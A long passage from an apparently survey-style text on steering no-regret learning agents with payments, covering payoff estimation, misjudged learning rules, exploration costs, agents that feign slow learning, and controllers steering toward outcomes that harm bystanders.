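If each estimated payoff can be off by ε, a comparison between two of them can be off by 2ε. An agent may therefore gain up to 2ε by disobeying advice that is stable according to the estimates. To prevent this, the controller adds 2ε plus a small bonus to each agent's payment when everyone obeys. It pays 2 to an agent that obeys while another does not. The 2.5 offer in the stag hunt had a margin of 0.5 over joint gathering, so it could tolerate errors below 0.25 in each payoff, but not an error of 1 in one of them.

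The controller also has to choose what to steer towards. Its options are the correlated equilibria with payments described earlier, under which no agent gains by disobeying. Zhang and colleagues write such a plan as a distribution μ over joint recommendations and payments Pᵢ(s, a), which can depend on both the recommendations s and the actions a. The value of the plan to the controller is

F(μ, P) = E[U₀(a) − Σᵢ Pᵢ(a, a)]

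where U₀ is the controller's own payoff and Pᵢ(a, a) is what it pays agent i when everyone obeys. If all these payments are zero, the plan is an ordinary correlated equilibrium. The controller can compute the best plan by linear programming in time polynomial in M.

A controller can sometimes pay less by making payments depend on its advice as well as on the agents' actions. Suppose two agents each choose X or Y. The first earns 1 if the choices differ, the second earns 1 if they match, and the controller must never let both choose X. It can recommend (X, Y), (Y, X) and (Y, Y) equally often. When the second agent is told to choose X, it knows that the first will choose Y and would rather match it, so the controller promises it 1 for obeying. This happens in a third of rounds, so the controller pays 1/3 per round on average. If payments depended only on the actions, it would have to pay at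 least 1/2.

The proof that the controller can't gain more than F*, the best plan's value, assumes that no agent would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. The average of what the controller and these agents do is then close to a correlated equilibrium with payments, so it can't be worth much more than F*. A controller that starts without knowing the payoffs can come within order T^(−1/4) of F*. Each measurement phase takes about T^(2/3) rounds, which, ignoring constants, adds up to 40,000 of a million rounds in the stag hunt.

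### Games seen only through their outcomes

Yorulmaz and Başar extended payoff learning to sequential games in which the controller sees only the path of play. Their method tests fixed payments. Let θ be the amount by which an agent's best action beats some action a. If the controller pays Δ for a and nothing for the other actions, a becomes the best choice exactly when Δ exceeds θ.

The controller keeps an interval that contains θ and tests two payments, one quarter and three quarters of the way along it. If the agent plays a in at least three quarters of the rounds when the payment is Δ, the controller concludes that θ is not much above Δ. If the agent plays a in at most one quarter of the rounds, the controller concludes that θ is not much below Δ. A share between one quarter and three quarters is inconclusive, but θ can't be close to both payments, so at least one of the two tests is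 conclusive. In simultaneous games with several agents, each pair of tests shortens the interval by at least a tenth.

For gathering beside a hunter in the scaled stag hunt, θ is 0.2. The first two tests offer 0.25 and 0.75. At 0.75 the agent clearly prefers to gather, which lowers the upper end of the interval from 1 to 0.8. If C is 1 for both agents, each of these tests takes 9,216 rounds, and later tests take longer. The total number of rounds for a simultaneous game is of order Mn³C²/ε², which grows in proportion to M, while the earlier bound by Zhang and colleagues contains M³.

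Sequential games add the problem that agents may rarely reach some decision points. If they reach one with probability r per round, the bound on the length of a test grows like 1/r². For a decision point reached once in a hundred rounds, the bound is larger by a factor of 10,000, and no method can avoid a factor of about 100. The controller must also test actions against every combination of complete plans, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

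Yorulmaz and Başar's full algorithm, Learn-Compute-Steer, combines measurement with steering. The controller spends about T^(3/4) of the first T rounds on measurement, or about 32,000 of the first million. Whenever it completes a set of estimates, it halves the permitted error and starts a new set. In the other rounds, it uses the latest estimates to improve its advice and steers the agents towards following it. Apart from logarithmic factors, the average payment shrinks like T^(−1/8) and the distance from obedience like T^(−1/4), the same rates as for a controller that sees only the moves but already knows the payoffs and the target. The controller's shortfall also shrinks like T^(−1/4).

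The averages reported for the stag hunt and Kuhn poker experiments cover only the steering rounds, so they exclude the controller's payments during measurement. In the stag hunt, the controller also knew its objective, the agents' average payoff, from the start and could not have learned it from their behaviour.

The assumption that agents learn separately in each context is a strong one here, because every test comes with a new label and the agents must start learning afresh each time. A person or program that generalises would carry habits from one test into the next. If an agent kept gathering out of habit, the controller would mistake the habit for a preference. Yorulmaz and Başar name relaxing this assumption as an important direction for future work.

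### A player who cannot pay

Payments make this kind of learning possible. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) studies a player who can influence a no-regret learner only through the player's own moves in the game. The paper compares the player's earnings with the Stackelberg value, the most the player could earn by committing to one fixed mix of actions and letting the learner choose a best reply. Earlier work showed that a player who knows the learner's payoffs can come arbitrarily close to this value.

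Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any method the player uses, some no-regret learning rule leaves the player short of the Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round in one of the two games. The player would succeed in either game if it knew which one it was in, so the obstacle is finding out the learner's payoffs rather than steering.

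A controller that can pay the agent can add a known amount to the reward for any single action and find the point at which the agent becomes indifferent. A player that can't pay is limited to the comparisons its own moves allow. The result applies to the worst case, where the learning rule can be tailored to defeat the player's method. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar show that the player can succeed if it knows more about the learning rule. Even then, it needs a safety margin, because at the Stackelberg equilibrium the agent is typically indifferent between the response the player wants and another response.

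### Large populations

Measuring every joint outcome is impractical when there are as many agents as a city has drivers. Widmer, Huang and He (2025), in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, avoid this by using mean-field games, in which the agents are so numerous and interchangeable that each one's reward depends only on its own situation and action and on how the population is distributed. At first, the controller doesn't know the rewards or how actions move agents from one situation to the next. The agents must have low regret over every stretch of rounds, not just in total, so playing well early can't offset playing poorly later.

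The simplest case has agents with no rewards of their own and a known target distribution μ*. If the current distribution is μ, the controller pays

R(μ) = μ* − μ + ‖μ* − μ‖∞

for each combination of situation and action. The first part pays more where there are too few agents. The second part, the largest absolute gap anywhere, adds the same amount everywhere and keeps the payments from becoming negative. All payments vanish when the population reaches the target.

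If the controller doesn't know how actions lead to new situations, it can't tell which distributions are possible. It therefore rewards agents for choosing actions in the target proportions in each situation. It picks the target that would be best under the most favourable model consistent with its data, and reconsiders only when its number of observations of some action in some situation has doubled. Either the target is as good as the controller expected, or the agents' behaviour gives it data to correct its model.

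When the agents have rewards of their own, the controller estimates them and adds payments to cancel them. Widmer and colleagues compare these payments with a baseline that tops up every action to the highest possible reward. If the agents' regret grows like √T, the total shortfall in the controller's objective and the total payments beyond the baseline both grow like T^(3/4) for several common classes of reward functions.

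The baseline may never shrink, even if the target is already an equilibrium. Suppose the target in a population version of the original stag hunt is for everyone to gather. Each agent earns 2, the highest possible reward is 5, and the controller pays every agent 3 per round to keep gathering, which it would do without the payment. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper schemes may exist.

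Their controller also has better information than one that sees only behaviour. In each round it observes the population's distribution and one random agent's actions and rewards, with some noise. This is realistic if the reward is something like travel time, which a city can record, but less so if drivers also care about comfort or safety.

### Right payoffs, wrong beliefs

Even a controller that knows exactly what an agent wants can misjudge how it will respond, because the agent may be wrong about the consequences of its actions. Suppose effort costs an agent 0.4 and succeeds half the time, and success is impossible without effort. A payment of 0.8 for success is just enough to motivate an agent that knows these odds. An agent that believes effort succeeds only a quarter of the time values the same offer at 0.2 and makes no effort. If the agent instead puts the chance of success at 80%,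 a payment of 0.5 is enough. On average, the controller then pays 0.25 and the agent, which expected to break even, loses 0.15.

*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) simulated this problem over several steps. The controller knew the true dynamics and the costs of the agent's actions. When the agent's beliefs were wrong, the controller promised more in total but paid less and did better than when they were right. The agent expected more than it received. A controller that understands an agent's mistakes can therefore profit from them.

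In further simulations, the controller had to infer the agent's beliefs from its actions, starting from about 300 candidate models. When the true model was among the candidates and each episode had three steps, the controller's estimate converged to it within 200 episodes. With one step per episode, some trials ended on the wrong model because the agent rarely reached the situations that would have distinguished the models. When Yılmaz and colleagues removed the true model from the list, the estimate no longer settled, although a very similar candidate remained. Small errors in the estimated beliefs sometimes caused large changes in payments and in the controller's losses. These simulations cover one small problem with a single agent, and no theorem yet establishes when such learning succeeds.

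### Wrong payoffs in a language-model system

In *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents*, Wang (2026) trained a controller on simulated payoffs. The controller set a quality target and a cost subsidy for a system built on a language model. A learned response model then chose how much of the conversation to keep, how detailed the prompts should be and how freely the system could use tools. The experiments therefore test the payoff estimates, not whether a language model responds to incentives.

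The simulator's estimates were poor. Wang compared them with 630 real records, measuring cost in tokens, the units of text that a language model processes:

| | Simulated average | Real average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per turn | 827 | 347 | 0.355 |
| Quality score | 0.856 | 0.887 | 0.028 |

The quality averages were close, but the simulator could barely predict which responses would be good. It also missed abrupt changes. More detailed prompts could raise the cost more than twentyfold, and a generous tool budget could lead the system to call tools that didn't exist. One controller trained on these payoffs recommended settings outside the safe range 79.7% of the time, and an earlier one did so 99.3% of the time.

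Wang restricted the settings to ranges that had worked in real trials. In a test of 300 turns, the best repaired controller used 17.4% fewer tokens than a cautious baseline, with no statistically significant difference in quality. But the restricted ranges allowed too little tool use for programming tasks. In a replay of past tasks, 64.1% of the programming tasks that needed tools received too small a budget. A second correction cut this to 1.0%, while the estimated token savings fell from 47.2% to 34.9%.

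A theorem in the same paper shows that if the simulated value of every policy is within δ of its real value, a policy within ε of the best in simulation is within ε + 2δ of the best in reality. The factor of 2 arises, as in the 2ε margin, because comparing two policies involves two errors. Wang didn't estimate δ, and with a quality correlation of 0.028 there is little reason to assume it is small.

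### Payoffs that change after measurement

All these learning guarantees assume that payoffs stay fixed. Wang warns that updating the underlying language model, or changing its prompts or tools, may require a new calibration. Drivers' preferences change too, for example when fuel becomes more expensive.

Drift in the agents' payoffs limits how accurate any measurement of them can be. In the setting of Zhang and colleagues' lower bound, the error after T rounds can be as large as C/(2√T). If payoffs drift by up to v per round, they may also have moved by as much as vT by then. For C = 1 and v equal to one millionth, the sum of these two errors is smallest after about 4,000 rounds, when it is about 0.012. Measuring for longer increases the total because the early data are out of date. The smallest total error is proportional to the cube root of v, so payoffs that drift a thousand times more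 slowly allow estimates only ten times as precise.

A change in the agents' rewards can also take a long time to show in their behaviour. Suppose two agents using multiplicative weights have hunted together for 1,000 rounds in the original stag hunt, where hunting beside a hunter earns 1 more than gathering. The reward for gathering beside a hunter then rises from 4 to 6. Joint hunting immediately stops being an equilibrium, but for each agent, hunting's cumulative reward is still about 1,000 ahead of gathering's, and that lead shrinks by only 1 per round. The agents therefore keep hunting together for most of the next 1,000 rounds, while the controller sees full compliance and pays nothing.

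Measuring again would reveal the change earlier, but only if the controller uses fresh signals and the agents treat them as a new start. If the agents carry over their old totals, the new measurement will at first show their old preferences. Each measurement also costs money and makes the agents deviate from the target, so the controller must decide how often to measure again when the agents appear to be behaving well.

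## When the controller misjudges how the agents learn

A controller that knows the agents' payoffs exactly can still fail if it misjudges how they learn. The no-regret theorems cover every learning rule that keeps regret low, so they apply even if the controller is wrong about which of these rules the agents use. But some agents have regret that never fades, and for them the theorems give no bound on missed rounds or payments.

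### Agents outside the no-regret theorems

Suppose each agent in the original stag hunt plays the best reply to its partner's last action. Two agents that have just hunted together keep hunting. But if one gathers by mistake, it returns to hunting in the next round just as its partner switches to gathering, and they keep swapping roles. Each alternates between earning 0 and 4, for an average of 2. Always gathering would have averaged 3, so each agent has a regret of 1 per round for as long as the game lasts.

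An agent that never stops experimenting has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the controller offers two agents the insurance payment in the scaled stag hunt, but each still gathers in a random 5% of rounds. Each has a regret of about 0.01 per round, and the controller pays each of them 47,500 over a million rounds. The controller can no longer count on its payments fading, although the insurance still makes hunting the better action and would also get the role-swapping pair to hunt at once.

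In games with several steps, low regret may be too hard for any practical agent to achieve. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm lets even two independent learners keep their regret low in every Markov game. According to *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022), an agent that sees only its opponents' actions would also need an impractical number of rounds to match the best fixed policy. Agents using CFR+ avoid these obstacles in small card games because they can work through every branch of the game tree.

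### Steering as a control problem

Huang and colleagues replace the limit on regret with an assumption about memory, partly because people tend to give recent events too much weight. Markovian agents choose their next policy using only their current policy and the current rewards:

πₜ₊₁ ~ f(· | πₜ, r + uₜ)

Here πₜ is the agents' joint policy at step t, r is their original reward, uₜ is the controller's payment and f is the learning rule, which may involve chance. Some no-regret learners are also Markovian. For example, multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate is Markovian because an agent's current probabilities summarise its running totals. The definition also covers agents that remember the last m steps, if the controller treats those m steps together as the current state.

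Steering such agents is a control problem. The state is the agents' joint policy, which in the stag hunt is the probability that each of the two agents hunts stag. At each of T steps, the controller chooses a payment and f determines the next state. A controller that knows f can base each payment on the current policy and the time left. One that doesn't know f also needs the history, which is its only evidence about how these agents learn.

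Huang and colleagues' controller has a simulator for each rule on its finite list F of candidates. It looks for the payment strategy that maximises

(1/|F|) Σ_f E[ β·G(π_{T+1}) − Σₜ C(πₜ, uₜ) ]

where G scores the final policy, C is the expected payment at each step and β sets how much the final policy matters relative to cost. The controller solves this problem in simulation before it meets the real agents. The resulting strategy already specifies how to respond to whatever they do.

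Any strategy that improves on the solution's cost or final score for one candidate must do worse on something else. A good average over candidates could still include a failure against one of them. Huang and colleagues prove that a large enough β prevents this if some strategy works well against every candidate. For the stag hunt with payments of up to 10, 500 steps, two candidates and a tolerance of 0.01, their formula requires a β of 2 million. In the experiment described below, they chose values of 20 and 70 by trial, so this guarantee does not cover the strategies they tested.

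The objective depends only on the policy after the last step. A controller could meet it by steering the two agents in a stag hunt to mismatched actions, even though they would not keep playing them once the payments stopped.

### How far payments can move a policy-gradient learner

Policy-gradient methods adjust an agent's action probabilities directly, in the direction that raises its reward. Under natural policy gradient, the agent updates the probability of each action a by

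πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ πₜ(a)·exp(α·A(a))

where α is the learning rate and A(a) is how much better the action is than the agent's average behaviour, payments included. In the stag hunt, this is multiplicative weights in another notation. With payments included, the logarithm of the ratio between an agent's hunting and gathering probabilities rises at each step by

α(3q − 2 + s)

if its partner hunts with probability q and the controller pays s for hunting.

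Huang and colleagues prove that payments can bring such learners as close as desired to the best possible score, from any starting policy that gives every action some probability. This requires enough steps, a high enough cap on payments, and a score that does not jump when the policy changes slightly. In the simplest version of the proof, the controller cancels the original differences between actions and replaces them with a push of the same size at every step. It also adds the same amount to the payment for every action so that none is negative.

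Raising an agent's probability of hunting from 10% to 99% means raising its log-odds of hunting by 6.8. With α = 0.01 and 500 steps, the reward for hunting must exceed the reward for gathering by an average of 1.36. While both agents hunt only 10% of the time, the original game favours gathering by 1.7, so the controller has to add about 3.1 to the reward for hunting. Halving either α or the number of steps doubles the required average advantage. A controller that overestimates α therefore adds too little reward to finish in time.

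The theorem also covers agents with noisy or biased estimates of their advantages, as long as the estimates point in roughly the right direction on average. The worst-case bound on a single payment then grows exponentially with the number of steps, but Huang and colleagues note that the controller will rarely need to pay that much.

### What the list of candidates must contain

When the controller doesn't know the agents' learning rule, its guarantees depend mostly on two assumptions. The true rule must be on the controller's list of candidates, and the controller must be able to tell the candidates apart early enough to use what it has learned.

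Huang and colleagues call a list of candidate learning rules identifiable if the controller can pay the agents in a way that reveals the true rule with high probability within a set number of steps. A list is identifiable if, at every policy, some payment makes the candidates predict clearly different responses. The number of steps needed then grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. For two groups of learners with mean learning rates of 0.7 and 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, their bound gives about 180 steps for a 1% chance of error. A successful strategy exists if the controller can also steer the agents to the target in the remaining steps, whatever policy they might have after exploration.

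The controller must also know the agents' payoffs, because different combinations of payoffs and learning speed can produce the same behaviour. Without payments, an agent with a learning rate of 1 and a preference of 1 for gathering learns exactly like an agent with a learning rate of 0.5 and a preference of 2. The formula above suggests that the controller can tell the two effects apart by paying two different amounts while the partner's policy barely changes, because the difference between the agent's responses then depends only on α.

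A player that knows an agent's learning rule can infer the agent's payoffs, even if it cannot pay the agent. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar show this for two-action learners whose payoff rises at every step, and for a family of rules that includes natural policy gradient, if the player knows the step sizes.

### Tuned to the wrong speed

Huang and colleagues tested controllers that misjudge how fast the agents learn. Two agents used natural policy gradient in the stag hunt for 500 steps, with random learning rates that averaged 0.7 for slow learners and 1.0 for fast ones. The researchers trained one payment strategy for each speed, and a third for a controller that wasn't given the average but observed a sample of the learning rate at every step and updated its belief about the average. A run succeeded if the agents' total payoff ended within 0.01 of the maximum of 10.

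| Strategy | Slow learners: success | Slow learners: cost | Fast learners: success | Fast learners: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Tuned to fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Updates its belief | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

When the controller underestimated the agents' speed, its total payment rose from 5.6 to 8.2. When it overestimated their speed, it usually missed the target, even though the slow learners were only 30% slower than it assumed. A run counted as a success only if both agents hunted more than 99.9% of the time, so the success rates don't show how badly the failed runs went. A pair that just missed this standard would keep hunting together without payments, but a pair that had drifted to gathering would not.

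If reaching the target mattered most, the controller would have done best to assume slow learners from the start. Updating beliefs saved 2.1 per run when the learners were fast, but left 13% of runs with slow learners short of the target. The controller probably had enough evidence to recognise the slow learners in those runs, since ten observations would typically favour the correct speed by about 150 to 1. Huang and colleagues report that the belief-updating strategy was unstable in training. To make learning easier, they also rewarded the strategies for good policies at every step of training, so the strategies they tested optimised a somewhat different objective from the theory's.

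### Learners that slow down when paid

Assuming that agents learn slowly and paying them more can backfire if higher payments slow their learning. Huang and colleagues simulated "avaricious" agents, which learn more slowly when payments are high and so may collect more money before reaching the target. Ten agents with no payoffs of their own each chose between A and B, and the controller's score was the probability that all ten chose A. Each agent initially chose A a third of the time. A score of 0.9 would require each to choose A about 99% of the time.

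An agent's average learning rate was

1.5 − b·max(V − λ, 0)

where V is its expected payment, λ is the threshold above which payments slow it down and b is its sensitivity. The threshold was 0.25, 0.75 or infinite, and an infinite threshold means that payments never slow the agent. The controller didn't know any agent's threshold, so it faced 3¹⁰ = 59,049 candidate models. Huang and colleagues raised b from 1 to 10 as the agents' policies changed, to make mistakes about the thresholds more costly.

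Suppose b is 10, λ is 0.75 and an agent already chooses A 90% of the time. If the controller offers a reward of 1 for choosing A, the agent's expected reward is 0.9 and its average learning rate falls to zero. If the controller offers 0.83, the expected reward is about 0.75 and the agent learns at the full rate of 1.5.

To discover a threshold, the controller must pay more than it, because below it all the agents learn at the same speed. Even then the evidence is noisy. With b at 1 and the maximum payment of 1, a threshold of 0.75 lowers the average learning rate by only 0.25, half a standard deviation. Huang and colleagues trained an exploration strategy to identify the thresholds as reliably as possible, and it was almost always right after about 30 steps, whereas random payments took more than 300 steps.

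The controller explored for 30 steps, then treated the most likely model as true for the remaining 470. Huang and colleagues tested this on a group with thresholds of 0.75, a group with infinite thresholds and a group with five agents of each kind. The cost and the final distance from the target were close to those of a controller that knew the thresholds from the start. When the controller made random payments for the first 30 steps instead, the agents ended much further from the target. However, the controller received a sample of every agent's learning rate at each step. A controller that saw only the agents' choices would presumably need to explore for longer.

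### Steering neural networks by their behaviour

A neural network policy can have too many parameters for the controller to use as the state, and its owner may keep them private. Huang and colleagues therefore also tested a controller that observed only what the agents did. Two agents moved around a 3 × 3 grid with a stag in one corner and hares in the opposite one. Agents that reached the stag together earned 0.25 each, while an agent that reached the hares alone earned 0.2. Each agent was a neural network with thousands of parameters and learned with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method.

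At each step, the controller observed 256 plays of the game and set eight rewards based on which animal an agent reached and whether its partner reached it too. The agents learned to go for the hares without these rewards, but learned to reach the stag together when the controller provided them.

The controller had trained against simulated agents with the same learning rule as the agents in this test. The test therefore shows that the controller can use agents' behaviour in place of their policies, but not that it could steer neural networks that learn differently from the simulated agents. The existence theorem doesn't cover such agents either.

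### Fitting the learning rule from a few observations

*Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes* (Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, developed at the same time, that needs no list of candidates. The controller makes small random payments, observes how the agents' policies change and fits a polynomial to the responses. Many polynomials would fit a handful of observations, so the controller considers only those in which the agents' probabilities remain valid and the agents move towards actions that pay them more. It then uses model predictive control, which means it plans several payments ahead, makes the first one, measures the agents' policies again and revises the plan.

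In a stag hunt with the same threshold of 2/3, four observations were enough to steer two agents that initially hunted 40% and 30% of the time. Over 100 starting points, the final hunting probabilities were within about 0.0002 of 1 on average. When a small neural network replaced the polynomial, they were 0.66 away. But this test favoured the method, because the agents followed replicator dynamics, which is a polynomial rule. In a game where one agent wanted their actions to match and the other wanted them to differ, the agents' learning rule was not a polynomial, and the average final error was about 0.1 even with 50 observations.

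Canyakmaz and colleagues prove that, for any smooth learning rule, some polynomial approximates it as closely as desired over a fixed period. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a controller can find that polynomial from a few observations. Frequent measurement can make up for some of the error. In a chaotic version of rock-paper-scissors, where long-range prediction is infeasible, the controller still brought the agents to the mixed equilibrium after 11 observations, using fines as well as payments. However, Huang and colleagues' strategy for fast learners also responded to the agents' current policy at every step, and it still failed with 87% of slow learners.

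Both methods assume that the controller knows the payoffs, and they differ most in how they explore. Canyakmaz and colleagues keep the random payments small to limit their cost, but the controller would not learn from such small payments that an agent slows down above a threshold of 0.75. Huang and colleagues' comparison with random payments tested this difference in exploration, not the polynomial method as a whole.

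### When the true rule is not on the list

Huang and colleagues give a bound for a true rule that is very close to a candidate. If the two rules' predictions for a single step differ by at most ε in total variation, a measure that runs from 0 to 1, the expected final score after T steps changes by at most Tε times the maximum score. This bound is too loose to be very useful in a long run. If learners average 0.71 and the nearest candidate is 0.70, ε is about 0.013. Over 500 steps, the bound is then more than six times the maximum score, although the real loss would probably be small.

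When the agents' true learning rule is far from every candidate the controller considers, the best guide is a general theorem about Bayesian learning, which *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) attributes to Berk (1966). If a learner gives the truth zero probability from the start, its belief concentrates on the candidates whose predictions are closest to the truth in KL divergence. Huang and colleagues assume that the true rule is among the controller's candidates, so applying the theorem to steering is an inference.

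Suppose the learners average 0.5, but the controller considers only 0.7 and 1.0. After ten observations, it will typically favour 0.7 by more than 100,000 to 1. If the true average were 0.7, the odds would be only about 150 to 1, so the controller is more confident when it is wrong. It then pays too little, as the strategy for fast learners did. To catch this error, the controller should also check whether the value it favours fits the data at all. After 25 observations, an average of 0.5 would be more than three standard errors below 0.7.

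The controller's own payments can keep it from seeing evidence against a wrong belief. Esponda and Pouzo's *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) describes such a situation. In this equilibrium, a decision-maker's action is the best one given its belief, and its belief is the best available explanation of the data that this action produces. According to *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026), the actions of decision-makers who don't plan ahead can, in many learning problems, settle only on such an equilibrium. A controller that believed its agents were avaricious could get stuck in a similar way if it always kept payments below 0.25, because it would never find out whether larger ones would work.

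### Agents that pretend to learn slowly

Huang and colleagues' avaricious agents follow a fixed formula, but an agent that looked ahead could learn slowly on purpose so that the controller mistook it for a slow learner. The belief-updating strategy gave slow pairs 10.5 and fast pairs 6.1, a difference of 2.2 per agent. That is little incentive to deceive the controller in the stag hunt, where an agent loses 3 for each round the pair spends gathering together instead of hunting together. In the ten-agent game, the agents have no payoffs of their own to lose by delaying. These comparisons are inferred from the reported figures, and no experiment in the paper includes agents that plan such a deception.

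Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, analyse deception in a related problem. A leader sets incentives for a single follower while estimating a number that only the follower knows. The follower knows how the leader learns and can distort its actions to mislead the leader, but the total squared distortion over T rounds cannot exceed C. In the worst case, the leader's total loss grows like the larger of log T and C, up to a maximum of order T. The average loss per round therefore shrinks to zero over a long game if C is fixed, but not if C grows in proportion to T. The leader can achieve the best possible growth rate for its total loss by averaging its observations, without knowing C.

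Manipulation can even help a leader that learns badly. In one example, the leader used only its latest observation and estimated the hidden number at about 46% of its true value. A little manipulation raised the estimate to 48% and lowered the leader's average loss by about 0.3%, but more manipulation raised the loss by about 6%. The hidden number affects the follower's costs, not its learning speed, so the result only suggests that the same could happen in steering.

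One defence is for the controller to react more slowly. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) considers an agent that discounts future rewards by a factor of γ per round. If payoffs are between 0 and 1 and the controller waits D rounds before using what it has observed, the agent will give up at most γᴰ/(1 − γ) now to mislead it. With γ = 0.9, waiting 50 rounds reduces this limit to about 0.05. With γ = 0.99, the same protection takes about 760 rounds, longer than Huang and colleagues' entire 500-step run. A controller with a deadline may therefore be unable to use this defence against patient agents.

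### Exploring when there is only one run

The controller can practise in simulators, but it has to change the real agents' rewards to find out which candidate model of their learning is true, and it cannot reset the agents afterwards. Huang and colleagues' existence result assumes that the controller can still steer the agents to the target after exploring. This assumption would fail for an agent that permanently dropped an action, but it holds for learners that use natural policy gradient if the added rewards can be large enough, because they never give up an action completely.

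Agents with long memories can also make exploration very slow. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) studies a player who tests a learner through the player's own moves. A learner that weighs its whole history may not respond to a new test until that test has run longer than all the earlier ones combined. The paper shows that the total time can grow exponentially with the number of tests, but grows only polynomially for learners with low regret over every stretch of rounds. A controller that can pay agents has more influence over them than this player does, but the delay affects it too.

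Huang and colleagues' objective also leaves out everything that happens along the way except the payments. If two delivery robots collided during the 30 exploratory steps, the controller's score would not change. A controller could add a penalty for dangerous policies at every step, but it would have to predict the danger before it knew which learning rule the agents followed. Small payments like those of Canyakmaz and colleagues keep the agents closer to their current behaviour but reveal less about how they learn. Neither paper proves that exploration is safe. A more cautious controller might make only payments that look safe under every candidate rule it has not yet eliminated, but this would protect the agents only if their true rule was among them.

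## Harmful targets and hostile controllers

The steering theorems require the target to be an equilibrium, but not to be good for anyone. Zhang and colleagues' scheme works for any pure Nash equilibrium, so a controller could use it to move two agents from joint hunting to joint gathering. In the original stag hunt, this takes a smaller promised payment than moving them the other way. Promising each agent just over 1 for gathering while the other hunts makes gathering dominant. Making hunting dominant requires promising just over 2 for hunting while the other gathers. In both cases the controller pays nothing once the agents comply.

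Zhang and colleagues' proof about mixed targets uses a controller that tries to minimize the agents' total payoff. The controller can't steer the agents to the worst equilibrium using only payments whose average shrinks to zero over time, but it can if it also sends them advice.

The agents have some protection against a controller that can only add to their rewards, but people outside the game have none. An agent with no regret earns at least as much as its safest action guarantees, and the controller cannot lower that guarantee. In the stag hunt, gathering always earns at least 2, so the controller can lower each agent's reward from 5 to 2 but no further in the long run.

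A controller can do harm because its objective leaves someone out, because it serves its own interests, or because it is attacking the agents.

### An objective that leaves someone out

Suppose a bystander takes no part in the stag hunt but loses 12 whenever both agents hunt.

| Outcome | Agents' total | Bystander | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt | 10 | −12 | −2 |
| One hunts | 4 | 0 | 4 |
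| Both gather | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A well-meaning controller that counts only the agents' payoffs steers them to joint hunting. Its score rises from 4 to 10, while total welfare falls from 4 to −2. All the guarantees hold, so the agents reach the target and the average payment shrinks to zero. Without steering, 73.6% of starting pairs would have led to gathering, and long-run total welfare would have averaged about 2.4.

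Learning the agents' payoffs more accurately would not help, because the methods for doing so infer payoffs from choices and the bystander makes none. The controller has to find out about the bystander another way, or at least allow for the possibility that one exists. If it assigns probability q to there being such a bystander, joint hunting has an expected value of 10 − 12q, so hunting is better than gathering only if q is below one half.

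Ma and colleagues give an example where it is easy to imagine the missing party. Two farmers share a pasture, and each sheep sells for √(30 − n) if they graze n sheep in total. Without the controller, they graze 12 each and earn 58.8 together. The controller wants them to graze 10 each, which would raise their total to its maximum of 63.2. In simulations with 10 million rounds, the farmers grazed 10 each 98% of the time.

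In this story, the price falls because crowded sheep are less well fed. But the same formula could describe two sellers whose price falls because buyers want each extra unit less. The controller would then be organising a cartel. The sellers would gain about 4.5 per round, while the buyers' surplus, which is what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay, would fall by about 15.7. Ma and colleagues call their target socially optimal, which is correct only if it affects nobody but the two farmers.

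### When the payments stop

If the controller discovers the harm to the bystander and withdraws its offers, very little changes, because it was paying almost nothing by then. Joint hunting is an equilibrium of the original game, so learners such as multiplicative weights will keep hunting together, and harming the bystander, without the offers. The same persistence makes it cheap to steer agents to a good equilibrium.

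Having no regret does not guarantee that the effects of steering will last. In Zhang and colleagues' proof about fixed budgets, the agents return to the worse equilibrium when the money runs out. The benefits of steering can therefore disappear too if the agents follow an unusual learning rule.

The controller has to steer again to undo the harm. An offer of 2 for gathering beside a hunter raises its reward from 4 to 6, as in the earlier example. After 1,000 rounds of joint hunting, two agents using multiplicative weights would therefore still hunt for most of the next 1,000, and the bystander would lose up to 12,000. An offer of 11 would shorten the delay to about 100 rounds. If the best outcome for everyone is not an equilibrium, the controller has to keep paying the agents indefinitely to maintain it.

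When the target is not an equilibrium, by contrast, the harm is expensive to maintain and ends soon after the payments stop. A controller that can only make payments must spend 3 per round to keep one agent hunting while the other gathers. If it stops paying, both agents have a reason to switch.

### Controllers that serve themselves

Because the average payment for an equilibrium target shrinks toward zero over time, a selfish controller needs only a small gain to profit from steering. In the stag hunt, the earlier bound limits the controller's spending to an average of 0.1 per round over a million rounds. A controller that gained 0.2 per round from joint hunting would make a profit while the bystander lost 12. If the target isn't an equilibrium, the controller has to keep paying, so it would profit only if its gain exceeded that permanent payment.

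Fines remove this second limit. Ma and colleagues simulated a prisoner's dilemma in which a mafia boss wants two prisoners to stay silent. Each prisoner loses 2 if both stay silent and 4 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer loses 1 and the silent prisoner loses 5, so betrayal is dominant. The boss makes silence dominant by raising the lone betrayer's loss from 1 to 2.5 and lowering the silent prisoner's from 5 to 1.5. Over 10,000 rounds, both prisoners stayed silent 85% of the time and the boss's changes cost 0.71 per round. Over 10 million rounds, the figures were 99% and 0.03.

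The boss spends almost nothing because the prisoners rarely trigger the threat. But silence is not an equilibrium of the original game, so the prisoners stay silent only while the threat remains. They are better off than if they had betrayed each other, and any harm falls on people outside the game.

### Agents that pay each other

Harmful steering can happen without an outside controller. Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, study people who let no-regret learners play for them and can instruct these learners to pay one another. They call a game stable if nobody gains by being the only one to pay.

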